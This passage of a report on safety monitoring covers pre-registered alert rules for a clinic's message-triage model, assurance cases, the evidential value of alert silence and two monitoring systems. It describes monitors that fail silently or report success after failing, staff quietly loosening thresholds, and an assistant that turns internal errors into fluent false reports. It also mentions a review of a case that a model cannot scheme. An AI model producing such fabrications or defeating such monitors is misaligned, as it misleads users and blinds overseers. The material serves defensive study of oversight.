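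1. It groups the noisy alerts and looks for patterns, such as a spike every night.
2. A language model proposes a change and writes a reason for it.
3. The software tests the proposal on past alerts. The new rule must keep every alert that the software has classed as critical, and less than 5% of the remaining alerts may be noise.
4. If the proposal fails, the software tries again, up to 30 times.
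5. Engineers decide whether to adopt it.

Yu and colleagues give the example of raising an alert threshold for processor use from 40% to 60%, on the grounds that 60% reflects the 95th percentile of the past 30 days. The software proposes such a change based on data it has already seen but applies it only to later data, so the change is not post hoc. However, the change does loosen the rule, and the reason given for it has two weaknesses.

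A threshold set at a percentile of the past 30 days' values rises when performance slowly declines, as the clinic's did with monthly recalibration. The test on past alerts also depends on the software's own classification of which were critical. To find noise, AlertGuardian adds an artificial alert that fires every minute, then looks for real alerts that behave like it. If a real alert has fired constantly for weeks because of a slow decline, the software could classify it as noise and propose a threshold that silences it.

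Engineers at Company-X accepted only 76 of 310 proposed threshold changes (25%) across four systems, although every one had passed the automatic tests. They accepted 158 of 194 proposals to merge duplicate rules (81%), but only 30 of 285 proposals to add time-based conditions (11%), such as ignoring a daily spike. Yu and colleagues explain that threshold changes can generalise too far and that time-based conditions often go wrong when workloads vary.

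AlertGuardian manages alerts about cloud systems, not AI models. If the clinic used something similar, the software could propose any change and might even be allowed to tighten a rule within its range. A person should still approve every looser threshold, and the model that sorts the messages should not help write the proposals. This precaution is used in ClinGuard, where people write the checking rules and the checks stay outside the process that optimises the agent.

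### An emergency tightening

Suppose the model marks a message about chest pain as routine and the patient is harmed. The last three daily counts were 6, 7 and 6, so no alert has fired. That evening the safety lead wants to lower the threshold to 5.

If she applies the new threshold to those three days, an alert fires at once. This would be a post hoc change, even though it makes the rule stricter, and the alert history would include an alert that the registered rule never raised. She can act without an alert by telling the nurses to start reading every message tonight and recording that as her own decision.

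She may still want a lower threshold from the next reading onwards. Waiting seven days for it to start, or for the safety board to approve a value outside the range, could put patients at risk. The clinic could therefore let one person sign off an emergency tightening that takes effect immediately and expires after 14 days unless the usual approvers confirm it. ClinGuard, designed by Wu and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. It can automatically reduce an agent's freedom to act, with a target response time of seconds for some signals, but a change to the rules needs review.

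The expiry date matters because a stricter rule has drawbacks too. At a threshold of 5, the clinic could expect about three false alerts a year, and more if bad days cluster. The person tightening the rule may also have an interest in the result, for instance if she has opposed the model from the start.

For a lasting change, a separate rule for missed urgent messages would suit the clinic better than a lower threshold on total errors.

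## What a registered rule adds to an assurance claim

At the end of May, the clinic wants a local hospital to accept its model as safe, and reports that rule TRIAGE-ERR-01 has raised no alerts since 1 March. The hospital can check when the rule was registered and replay the readings. It then has to judge how much evidence of safety three months without alerts provide. That depends on which statement about the model the rule tests, and on how likely an alert was if that statement was false.

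### Claims, evidence and assumptions

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or fit for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. The case supports a top-level claim with smaller claims, which rest on evidence (Adler and Klaes, 2022, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*). Each inference also relies on assumptions. If an assumption is false, the top-level claim can lack support even when all the smaller claims are true.

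Much of the evidence comes from before release, so Adler and Klaes recommend attaching measurements to claims and assumptions and checking them once the system is in use. For instance, if a case assumes a dangerous situation is rare, the operator can count how often it occurs.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator, or SPI. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an SPI as a metric with a threshold, tied to one claim in a safety case. The metric's values must be measured, not derived from theory. Comparing them with the threshold gives a result of true or false. A false result is called a violation and counts against the claim.

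A metric is a safety performance indicator (SPI) only if it has a threshold and a safety claim depends on it. If a car's camera misses 1% of the objects it should detect, nobody can say whether that is acceptable without knowing what the car's other sensors catch. Koopman and Kane call a metric that no safety claim depends on a key performance indicator. Their example is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes.

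The clinic's alert rule already has a metric and a threshold, but it needs a claim to become an SPI. It also has a persistence window and an approver, which the definition of an SPI does not mention.

A system can violate an assurance claim and keep running. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its fleet will have no more than one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be within that limit, so only the record of the whole fleet can show a violation.

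A violation is stronger evidence against a claim than the absence of violations is for it. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a violated safety performance indicator (SPI) means its claim is false, but that the claim can also be false without any violation. When the metric comes from a sample, even a violation doesn't prove the claim false, since three bad days in a row can be chance.

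UL 4600 also distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which may warn of harm before it happens. It does not allow a safety case to rely on lagging indicators alone. The clinic's count of wrongly sorted messages is a leading indicator, while a count of patients harmed by a missed message would be lagging.

### A small safety case for the clinic

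The clinic's case could have one top-level claim, one smaller claim and two assumptions. The evidence for the smaller claim is a January check of 6,200 messages, in which staff found that the model had sorted 2% wrongly.

| Part | Statement | Rule attached | What a breach obliges the owner to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Patients are acceptably safe when nurses give priority to the messages that the model marks as urgent. | Any patient harmed after the model marked an urgent message as routine | The whole argument, and the set of rules that gave no earlier warning |
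| Claim 1 | The model sorts less than 4% of messages wrongly. | TRIAGE-ERR-01 | Claim 1, which the clinic withdraws until it has found the cause and collected new evidence |
| Assumption A | Patients' messages are still like those of January. | The share of senders over 65 differs from January's by more than five percentage points for two weeks | The January evidence, which the clinic replaces with a new sample |
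| Assumption B | Urgent messages make up no larger a share of the errors than they did in January. | None | Nothing, because no rule tests it |

Writing the case down shows the gap in the last row. Claim 1 supports the top-level claim only if Assumption B holds, and the clinic cannot learn that the assumption has failed until a patient is harmed.

A violation calls for more than the registered response. Ratiu and colleagues derive three kinds of action from UL 4600: updating the safety case and its indicators, restricting operations, and changing the system. The clinic's register entry sets out the response but does not mention the safety case. It should also name the claim that an alert affects, who must revise that claim, and a deadline.

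The same requirement should apply when the duty manager overrides an alert. If the alert arose because a trainee mislabelled a batch of messages, Claim 1 may well still hold, but the assurance case should record the alert and the reason for discounting it. Otherwise the clinic could override every alert, and no reading would ever count against the claim.

Linking the rule to a claim also makes it harder to defend loosening the threshold. If the clinic raised the threshold from 8 to 10, the claim would still be "less than 4%", and the clinic would have to explain to the hospital why a rule that takes seven months on average to detect a 4% rate is a reasonable test of that claim.

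But the clinic can still choose an easy claim. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, which lets the case's author decide what safe means, although the standard has long lists of things to consider. A clinic that claimed an error rate below 15% would probably never see a violation. One remedy is for somebody else to set the threshold. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* makes the authorities responsible for developing safety thresholds for automated vehicles, in consultation with the manufacturer.

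### What silence is worth

Suppose a safe system has a 95% chance of producing no alerts over three months, and an unsafe system has a 20% chance. All figures in this example are invented. Three months without an alert is then 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If the hospital started with even odds that the system was safe, it should now put that chance at 4.75 ÷ 5.75, or about 83%.

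Now suppose that whenever an alert is about to fire, there is a 70% chance that staff secretly relax the rule to prevent it. Some of the cases that would have produced an alert become silent:

- Safe system: 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.70) = 0.985
- Unsafe system: 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.70) = 0.76

The ratio falls to 0.985 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.3, so the undecided hospital should raise its confidence only from 50% to 56%. Even much less interference would weaken the evidence.

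| Chance that staff relax the rule when it is about to fire | Silence favours safety by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.75 to 1 |
| 10% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 30% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 70% | 1.3 to 1 |

A more sensitive rule would not help much. Even if an unsafe system always triggered an alert, staff would suppress 70% of those alerts, so silence would be at most 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If the chance that staff secretly relax the rule is r, the limit is 1/r. For a hospital that puts that chance at even one in ten, the limit is 10.

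Registration changes the calculation even if it doesn't change how staff behave. When outsiders can see every change to a rule, they can separate quarters that were quiet under the original rule from quarters that became quiet after somebody relaxed it. Silence under the original rule favours safe by the full 4.75 to 1. A relaxation just before an alert would have occurred has a probability of 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 if the system is safe and 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 if it is unsafe, so it favours unsafe by 16 to 1. The alert itself would have favoured unsafe by the same ratio (0.80 ÷ 0.05). The hospital therefore loses no evidence when staff relax a rule and the register shows the change, provided that the hospital reads the register.

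This assumes that staff relax the rule as readily for true alerts as for false ones. If they mostly relax it when they have good reason to think an alert is false, a visible relaxation is weaker evidence of danger, and a hidden one does less to weaken the absence of alerts as evidence of safety.

The clinic can replace the invented probabilities with its own. If days are independent and the model is working normally, it is almost certain that there will be no alerts. The next table gives the chance of no alerts if the error rate had been 4% for the whole period.

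| Quiet period | Chance of silence at a 4% error rate | Silence favours a normal model by |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 77% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 30 days | 26% | 3.8 to 1 |
| 90 days | 1.5% | 65 to 1 |

A quarter without alerts is therefore strong evidence that errors did not double at its start, but weak evidence against a doubling that began last week or a smaller rise. If the error rate had been 3% throughout, the rule would have raised no alert for 90 days about 78% of the time, so the evidence against that rate is only 1.3 to 1. The 65 to 1 ratio against a doubling at the start of the quarter would drop to between 15 and 16 to 1 if there were a one-in-twenty chance that staff would secretly relax the rule.

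The hospital's final confidence also depends on its initial confidence. Silence worth 4.75 to 1 would raise that confidence from 90% to 98%, but from 10% to only 35%. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes this point about very strong claims. He and Bev Littlewood argued in 1993 that if a manufacturer claims less than one accident in a billion flying hours, the limited flying before certification adds almost nothing to the manufacturer's prior confidence. Strigini also accepts that such calculations usually assume the system and its use stay the same, which is normally wrong. He still finds them useful because a claim that fails under such favourable assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

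### "No registered alert fired" and "the system is safe"

The clinic could truthfully tell the hospital that version 1.0 of TRIAGE-ERR-01 took 92 readings between 1 March and 31 May and raised no alert, and that if the error rate had been 4% throughout, the probability of an alert would have been above 98%. That supports Claim 1, but the inference from Claim 1 to the top-level claim can fail in several ways.

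The rule may measure the wrong thing. TRIAGE-ERR-01 counts all errors together, so the model could miss about half of the urgent messages every day without triggering it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the same weakness in logs of software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene, for example by braking. Some logs record that the software failed but not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. The paper shows that an assessor who uses such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

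They also point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Similarly, a week without harm while the clinic's nurses read every message doesn't show that the alert was false.

The rule may also be unable to fire because a data feed has failed or nobody wrote the code for one of its clauses. The arithmetic is the same as for secret relaxation, so a 10% chance that the alert is broken cuts the ratio in the invented example from 4.75 to 3.4.

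Occasional false alerts help show that a monitor can fire. The one-day version of the clinic's rule should give about seven a year. If a year passes with none, the clinic should suspect the monitor, because a working one would have such a year by chance less than once in a thousand years. The three-day rule almost never gives a false alert when days are independent, so a lack of alerts doesn't show whether it is working. The daily error counts are a better check. With a normal model, only about one day in 57 has no errors in 200 messages, so a week of zeros probably means that nobody is really checking.

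Finally, the rule may cover only one of many possible failures. Suppose that half of the ways a system could be unsafe would leave the registered metric unchanged, as when a model starts leaking patients' names. In the invented example, the chance that an unsafe system triggers no alert becomes (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.575, and the ratio falls from 4.75 to about 1.7. Adding a rule for a different failure would help, whereas more readings of the same metric would still miss the failures that don't affect it.

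Nobody can list every failure, so Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One is violated when a loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator. An example would be the harm to the patient whose message about chest pain the clinic's model marked as routine. Claim 1 still holds, but the clinic has learned that its rules are not enough to protect patients. Another is violated when an indicator is violated again before staff have finished analysing the previous violation. The team has published these meta-SPIs as a starting point and has not yet validated them in practice.

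### Quiet periods as a reason to relax

People can also become overconfident when nothing goes wrong. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes "practical drift", in which operators loosen one safeguard after another to get more out of a system. Each change seems harmless because no accident follows, so the operators come to trust a system that no longer matches its safety case.

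Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. If the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, a safeguard should disengage the neural network. Suppose the operators let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, to reduce the time aircraft spend on the runway. Denney and Pai say that the metric must keep counting failures by the original standard. If the operators loosened the metric to match the safeguard, the count would show no change.

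Denney and Pai link each indicator to a model of how an accident could happen, and use operating data to recalculate the risk. Their numbers are illustrative:

1. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 test flights, which gives a starting estimate of 24 ÷ 32 = 75%. The indicator allows no more than two failures in ten uses.
2. After the operators relax the safeguard, it fails four times in ten, by the original standard.
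3. Adding the new results to the old gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%.
4. The calculated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about 1.5 times the approved figure. The official risk category does not change.
5. The operators then relax emergency braking too. The chance rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved figure and over the limit, although there may still have been no accident.

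A lagging indicator that waited for an aircraft to leave the runway would probably have been silent throughout.

### Updating confidence from operating data

A dynamic assurance case is one that its owner revises as operating data come in. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asks AI developers for something similar. It reviews Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue goals covertly against its developers' wishes. The review notes that aviation, rail and nuclear operators maintain a safety case for as long as the system runs, and says that an AI safety case should likewise define how staff collect signs of trouble and use them to update the estimate of remaining risk.

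Some researchers want to express the result as a number. Step 3 of the runway example does this with the standard Bayesian method for counts, which adds new successes and failures to the old ones. The method is simple, but a large amount of old evidence can outweigh a recent violation. In the example, the safeguard failed twice as often as its indicator allowed, yet the estimate fell only from 75% to 71%. A violation can even raise confidence. If an operator has seen eight successes and two failures, and then sees nine successes and one failure, the success rate rises from 80% to 85%, even if that one failure violates the rule.

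Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a rule meant to lower confidence as soon as a violation occurs. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, they are

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

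uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Ten readings without a violation give a belief of 0.83, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.17. If one of the ten is a violation, belief is 0.75, disbelief 0.08 and uncertainty still 0.17. The update first pools this new opinion with the existing one, which reduces uncertainty, and then moves some belief directly into disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations. Confidence therefore builds slowly over periods without violations but falls immediately when one occurs.

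Herd and Heinemann tried the rule on one claim about how well a neural network detects traffic cones at roadworks. On test images, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. They then ran it in a driving simulator and updated the claim after every ten frames of video, counting a frame as a violation if the network missed at least half of the nearby cones. Belief in the claim fell when violations occurred and recovered slowly afterwards. It rose during a stretch without violations. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty than the longer drives.

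The numbers moved in the intended directions in these runs, but that doesn't show that a system with a belief of 0.9 is safer in use than one with 0.7, or that the penalty is the right size. The simulator also supplied the correct answers, which a real car would not have. The team leaves tuning the thresholds and handling slower indicators, such as accident rates, to later work.

Two details of the test matter for any monitor that treats the absence of alerts as evidence. The software counts a frame with no cones as a success, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in cone detection. The method also assumes that each window of ten frames is independent of the others, although neighbouring windows often show much the same scene.

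*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how much can depend on the independence assumption. If software fails independently on 1% of uses, the chance of 1,000 uses without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If failures instead cluster completely, with a 1% chance that every use fails and a 99% chance that none does, the average failure rate is the same, but the chance of a clean run of any length is 99%.

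Salako and Zhao therefore use a form of conservative Bayesian inference in which the assessor includes some doubt about independence, then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with all of the assessor's beliefs. The method needs only a partial starting belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses the same approach to find the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future.

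A very long clean run can lower this cautious kind of confidence. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a piece of software fails independently once in 1,000 uses, and gives the other 5% to the possibility that it is the all-or-nothing kind. After 5,000 clean uses, her confidence in the independent kind drops to 11%, because software of that kind would almost certainly have failed by then. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds an exception for software simple enough to have no faults, such as some protection systems in nuclear reactors. Clean runs can't undermine confidence in that case, since perfect software never fails. The clinic's model makes about four errors a day, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

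The clinic has good reasons not to give the hospital a single confidence score. Adler and Klaes cite a review of methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments, which found "no plausible justification" for relying on any of them to decide which critical systems to deploy. A large case is hard to keep up to date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the problems as too much incoming evidence, the computing needed to revise arguments automatically, and a lack of agreed standards and trusted data for live safety indicators. The clinic has only four statements to maintain and one reading a day, so its safety lead can revise the case by hand and send the hospital the daily counts.

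## Two published implementations

Two papers from October 2026 come closest to showing pre-specified monitoring in working software. Wu set the rules for judging a monitor of an AI agent's output before running the monitor on a live system, where it found nothing during the period studied. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of checks for medical models that manufacturers retrain as new data arrive. The checks produced approvals, refusals and alerts on stored records, but the team had selected or altered some of those records to bring about a particular decision.

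### Errors that become plausible text

Wu's system is a personal assistant that has run on one Mac since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a nightly digest, and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents from April to June in which something failed while every automatic check reported success. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and people discovered about 70% of them by reading the output and finding it odd.

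Wu calls the most dangerous kind of failure "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into fluent, false text. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where the assistant should have had source material. A language model then wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, and the assistant sent it to the owner as a routine report. This happened before the real break-in at Hugging Face in July.

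The monitor looks for this kind of text every morning at 06:30. Five fixed rules search for:

- error codes in text meant for the user
- blogs or social media posts presented with phrases such as "research shows"
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications
- claims that two things are essentially the same, with no label for the strength of the evidence
- repeated filler, or headings with nothing under them

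If a rule fires, a language model reads the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The software discards any quotation that it can't find in the text, and if it finds none of them, the model's finding doesn't count. Wu added this safeguard after the monitor read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document and reported that the document broke off mid-word.

Many failures produce no text for such a monitor to check. Of 24 incidents that Wu labelled, the monitor could fully cover three and partly cover five. The other 16, such as a program that stopped without notice, produced no text for the user.

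### Fourteen test texts and a sabotage test

Wu's offline test used 14 texts. The fixed rules caught the six known fabrications, missed the four new ones, and flagged none of the four sound texts. The new fabrications included an invented conference acceptance and an invented co-author. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged half of all sound texts would flag none in a sample this small about 6% of the time.

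The misses show a weakness in the design. By default, the language model runs only when a fixed rule has fired, so it would not have checked the four new fabrications. Wu suggests that the model might recognise new kinds of fabrication, but under this default it would not check most of them.

Each detector also has to pass a sabotage test. For each of the six known fabrications, the test switches off the one rule meant to catch it and runs the monitor again. The text must then pass as clean. If the monitor still flags it, something other than that rule is triggering the flag, and the rule may be useless. All six texts passed once their rule was off. Wu adopted the test after finding that 67 of the system's other checks had been running empty commands for months.

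The clinic could add this step to its own tests on invented data by rerunning each case with TRIAGE-ERR-01 switched off, to confirm that nothing else raises the alert. Wu's test can't show that a rule catches unfamiliar failures, because it tests each rule on the incident the rule came from.

### Leaving shadow mode

Wu registered three criteria for switching the monitor from shadow mode to enforcing mode, in which its verdicts could also page the operator. All three had to hold:

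1. No false alert keeps recurring without a fix.
2. The monitor has caught at least one real fault, or has raised nothing at all.
3. A day without a verdict costs almost no calls to the language model.

Wu says these came before anyone read the shadow data, but the paper gives no date for them.

The trial's first live run, on 29 June, exposed a fault in the rule for repeated filler. The rule flagged the star ratings that about ten sources share, and it would have done so every day. Wu corrected it within hours. The registered shadow period began the next day and ran for 26 days, to 25 July, without a verdict. Wu checked the criteria a day early, on 24 July, but the last day was also clean, so the early check did not affect the result.

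A monitor that could never fire would meet all three criteria, because it would give no false alerts, raise nothing at all and cost nothing. Wu acknowledges that the monitor's value was unproven when it entered enforcing mode, but argues that waiting indefinitely for a real fault would itself be a bias. Changing one setting would also reverse the switch to enforcing mode. However, Wu could have planted a fabricated text in the live system during the trial and required the monitor to catch it, which would have tested every step from text to verdict.

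### Twelve days without a verdict

For the enforcing period, Wu froze a separate set of analysis rules:

- A recorded data field, not the label on a report, decides whether a day counts as shadow, enforcing or excluded.
- Entries from one known source of contamination don't count.
- One person judges each verdict the same day as right, wrong or inconclusive, and leaves the inconclusive ones out of the calculation of precision.
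- If a person finds a fault before the monitor does, the monitor has missed it.
- The team must report a quiet period as an absence of evidence, and may not call it a success.
- Corrections to the rules appear as amendments, with the original text left in place.

The period was meant to last 14 days, from 26 July to 8 August. Wu excluded the first day because the team had installed the data field partway through it, and lost the last day because the computer was off. None of the 12 remaining days had a verdict.

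Precision is the share of a monitor's alerts that are correct. With no alerts, it is zero divided by zero, so Wu reports it as undefined. The results from the 12 days support the narrower claim that switching to enforcing mode did not cause many false alerts or add any cost.

Wu describes three occasions on which the frozen rules overrode convenience:

- They excluded 26 July, the first day of enforcing mode and the most tempting one to include.
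- Two reports carried the enforcing label before the data field existed, and the rules required Wu to ignore the label.
- They prevented Wu from claiming 100% precision on the grounds that there had been no false alerts.

The first two are weaker evidence than they seem. Both concern days no later than 26 July, and Wu froze the rules on 31 July. By then the team had audited the first day of enforcing mode and found that verdicts weren't reaching the scores. The ban on claiming success from a quiet period is more convincing, because most of the period was still to come. It also mattered most, because a figure of 100% would have badly misled readers.

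A monitor may raise no alerts because there were no faults or because it couldn't detect them. Wu says the live data can't show which was the case, but a later event shows that the monitor could miss live faults. On 18 August, the operator noticed an invented credibility rating in a nightly digest, along with a social media source rated better than it deserved. The monitor had flagged neither, so both count as misses under the frozen rules, although they came after the registered period. Wu wrote a sixth rule for them that day.

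By 5 October the monitor had run 56 more times in enforcing mode without a verdict. Wu declined to publish a new result, because the protocol requires the team to declare a cut-off date before reading the data. But Wu had already counted the verdicts, so any new test period should start after 5 October.

### The monitor's own failures

While developing the monitor, Wu kept a log of its faults to the same standard as the log for the monitored system. The fault log has ten entries for the study period.

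| What went wrong | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor couldn't find the list of jobs, so it scanned three disabled ones and never passed on its scores | 5 days | Its report mentioned an out-of-date warning, and the operator traced the cause |
| It reported a sound document as cut off | One report | The operator checked the document |
| Trial runs wrote scores into the production record | Until an audit | Audit |
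| Its own tests added made-up failures to the production record about three times a day | About two months | Checks before the switch to enforcing mode |
| Its launcher never loaded the setting for enforcing mode | Since installation | Checks before the switch |
| Verdicts reached the scoring step too late to affect scores | 1 day | Audit |
| When the language model was 90% confident that a text was clean, the report showed 90% confidence in a fault | Fixed before it affected data | Same audit |
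| If the monitor failed to save its report, it recorded success | Unknown | Audit |
| It twice reported a fault in a working list of duplicate links | Would have recurred daily | The operator questioned the reports |
| Its list of failure codes was out of date, so it would have recorded a day of total failure as normal | Unknown | Audit of the code |

None were found through the monitor's ordinary operation alone. Wu's first draft listed eight, and comparing the draft with the project's change log revealed two more.

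The checks before the switch are the study's clearest practical benefit. Without them, Wu would have changed a setting that had no effect and then analysed a record full of failures that never happened. Wu could have found both faults with an ordinary checklist and no pre-registration, but preparing to apply registered criteria gave Wu a reason to look.

On 28 September, Wu found an eleventh fault. When a source ran more than once a day, the monitor read only its last section. Wu doesn't count this fault among the ten because it was discovered after the study, but it had been present from the start. The 26 shadow days and 12 enforcing days therefore covered less text than Wu believed, which makes the lack of verdicts even weaker evidence.

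### Checks that report success after failing

Between August and the end of September, Wu's team audited the rest of the system's checking tools by asking what each would report if the thing it checked had already failed. They found eight that could give a reassuring answer, or no warning, in exactly that situation. These were among them:

- A tool that verifies the chain of entries in an audit log reported success when the whole log was missing.
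- The integrity check for the assistant's stored notes only ever ran in the mode that resets its baseline. If somebody had emptied the store, the check would have accepted the empty version as normal the next day.
- Two metrics that nobody had ever measured counted as passing, because a placeholder stood where the measurement should have been.
- An alert for the loss of all language models searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. Its test passed because the test itself supplied the phrase.
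- A weekly health check passed for three months while testing the last backup model in place of the main one.

Wu's text monitor could not have detected these, since none of them produced text for the user. Some would also defeat the safeguards for a registered rule. If the clinic's log vanished and its verifier still reported success, only the digests held by the safety board would reveal the loss. If the clinic tests its monitor on invented messages, it should insert them at the point where real messages arrive. A test that inserts them later in the process can pass even when no real message would trigger the alert.

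One operator and an AI collaborator, Anthropic's Claude, built the monitor, labelled the cases, judged the results and reported on them. Claude also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu treats this overlap of roles as a reason to pre-register, and has published the code and labelled cases so that others can rerun the offline tests. The team had no independent reader for the text from the 12 live days, so others can't check whether it was free of faults. The study shows that a very small team can commit to its rules in two short documents and publish an unflattering result, but it doesn't establish how well the monitor catches new faults.

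### AEGIS and its ordered checks

Afdideh and colleagues at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm designed AEGIS to help manufacturers carry out approved plans, such as the FDA's, for changing a medical model. In each round, the software retrains the model on all the data so far. It then decides separately whether the new model may go into use and whether the released model is still safe.

The team tried AEGIS on hospital records from a public 2019 challenge to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They set aside 4,067 patients as a "golden" set, which never changes and never enters training. AEGIS applies four checks to the new model and stops at the first that settles the matter:

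1. Reject it if its sensitivity on the golden set, meaning the share of sepsis patients that it identifies, is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinicians for review if sensitivity is below 0.66, if specificity (the share of other patients that it correctly clears) is below 0.60, or if sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the 0.723 of the first approved model.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or if scores for fairness and similar qualities are too low.
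4. Otherwise, approve it.

The drift score is the share of 34 monitored features, such as vital signs, whose distribution has changed significantly. If 14 of the 34 have changed, the score is 0.41.

AEGIS raises an alert about the released model if, on the newest batch of patients, sensitivity is below 0.65, sensitivity is too far below the model's result on the golden set, or the drift score is above 0.90.

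Afdideh and colleagues stress that these thresholds are illustrative and that a manufacturer must derive its own from a formal risk analysis. The sensitivity floor does have an outside source, since it matches the average sensitivity of standard early-warning scores in published reviews.

The checks still have weaknesses as alert rules. The article gives the tolerance for the second alert condition as "0.020–0.030", so two engineers could choose different values and get different alerts. There is also a gap between drift scores of 0.70 and 0.90, which trigger neither extra monitoring nor an alert. A new model gets extra monitoring if 23 of the 34 features have changed, but can get full approval if 24 to 30 have changed. The team left this gap deliberately to keep the result from switching back and forth near a boundary. Separate levels for starting and ending extra monitoring would prevent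 the switching without leaving a gap.

### Eleven rounds of sepsis data

| Round | New batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision on the new model | Alert on the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial training data, 8,134 records | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.000 | Approve | No |
| 1–5 | About 1,626 real records each, same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0.000 | Approve each time | No |
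| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Approve with extra monitoring | No |
| 7 | 3,000 from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.000 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 with heavily distorted features | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | 3,000 resampled from the first hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 with added noise and many wrong labels | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject | Yes |

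The team reports that it designed each of the last five rounds to produce a particular decision. The results show that the software can reach every decision, but not how often it would be right about unplanned shifts.

The model's ability to rank patients hardly changed. In every round, the chance that it gave a random sepsis patient a higher score than a random patient without sepsis was between 91% and 93%. When sensitivity fell, specificity rose, which suggests that the models differed mainly in their cut-offs. The team set these from the training data, aiming for 75% sensitivity. Rejecting the last model was right because it missed 57% of sepsis patients at its cut-off, but a new cut-off might have fixed the problem. AEGIS adds each batch to the training data whatever the decision, so just over half of the training records were corrupt by the end.

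The tolerance of 0.015 is also tight for the amount of data. If sepsis is as common in the golden set as in the initial training data (8.8%), the set contains about 360 sepsis patients, and 0.015 corresponds to about five of them. When Afdideh and colleagues randomly resampled the data for round 7, they got the same decision only 59% of the time. They recommend that manufacturers with small samples use confidence intervals instead of single estimates, but their own sample is also small when measured by the number of sepsis patients.

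### A new model approved while the released one raises an alert

In round 8, AEGIS approved the new model and raised an alert about the released one. Both results can be right because they concern different models on different data.

The batch had only 100 patients, and the team had multiplied their monitored features by five and then shifted them by five standard deviations. The released model did badly on this batch and every feature had changed, so the alert fired. The new model had trained on 20,994 records, and the 100 distorted ones had little effect. AEGIS tested the new model on the golden set, which contains no distorted records, and measured a sensitivity of 0.697.

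Afdideh and colleagues argue that an alert about the released model strengthens the case for deploying the new one. That follows only if the new model does better on the patients now arriving, which its score on the golden set can't show. If a faulty sensor had caused the distortion, both models might fail. A registered response should therefore require staff to compare the two models on the new batch before replacing the released one.

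The round 8 approval also contradicts the published checks. In round 7, AEGIS sent a model to clinicians because its sensitivity, 0.702, was 0.021 below the reference. The round 8 model was 0.026 below, so the same check should have sent it to clinicians too. The article attributes the approval to a "gold-standard deferral", which its main text does not define. An auditor who applied the four listed checks to all eleven rounds would reach a different decision for round 8.

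### Drift detection at a second hospital

Afdideh and colleagues also ran a test without altering any records. They drew 100 batches of each size from the first hospital, where nothing had changed, and 100 from a second hospital. They then compared each batch with a reference sample from the first hospital. The table shows how often the drift score reached 0.30.

| Patients per batch | Batches from the second hospital that reached 0.30 | Batches from the first hospital that reached 0.30 | Average score, second hospital |
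|---|---|---|---|
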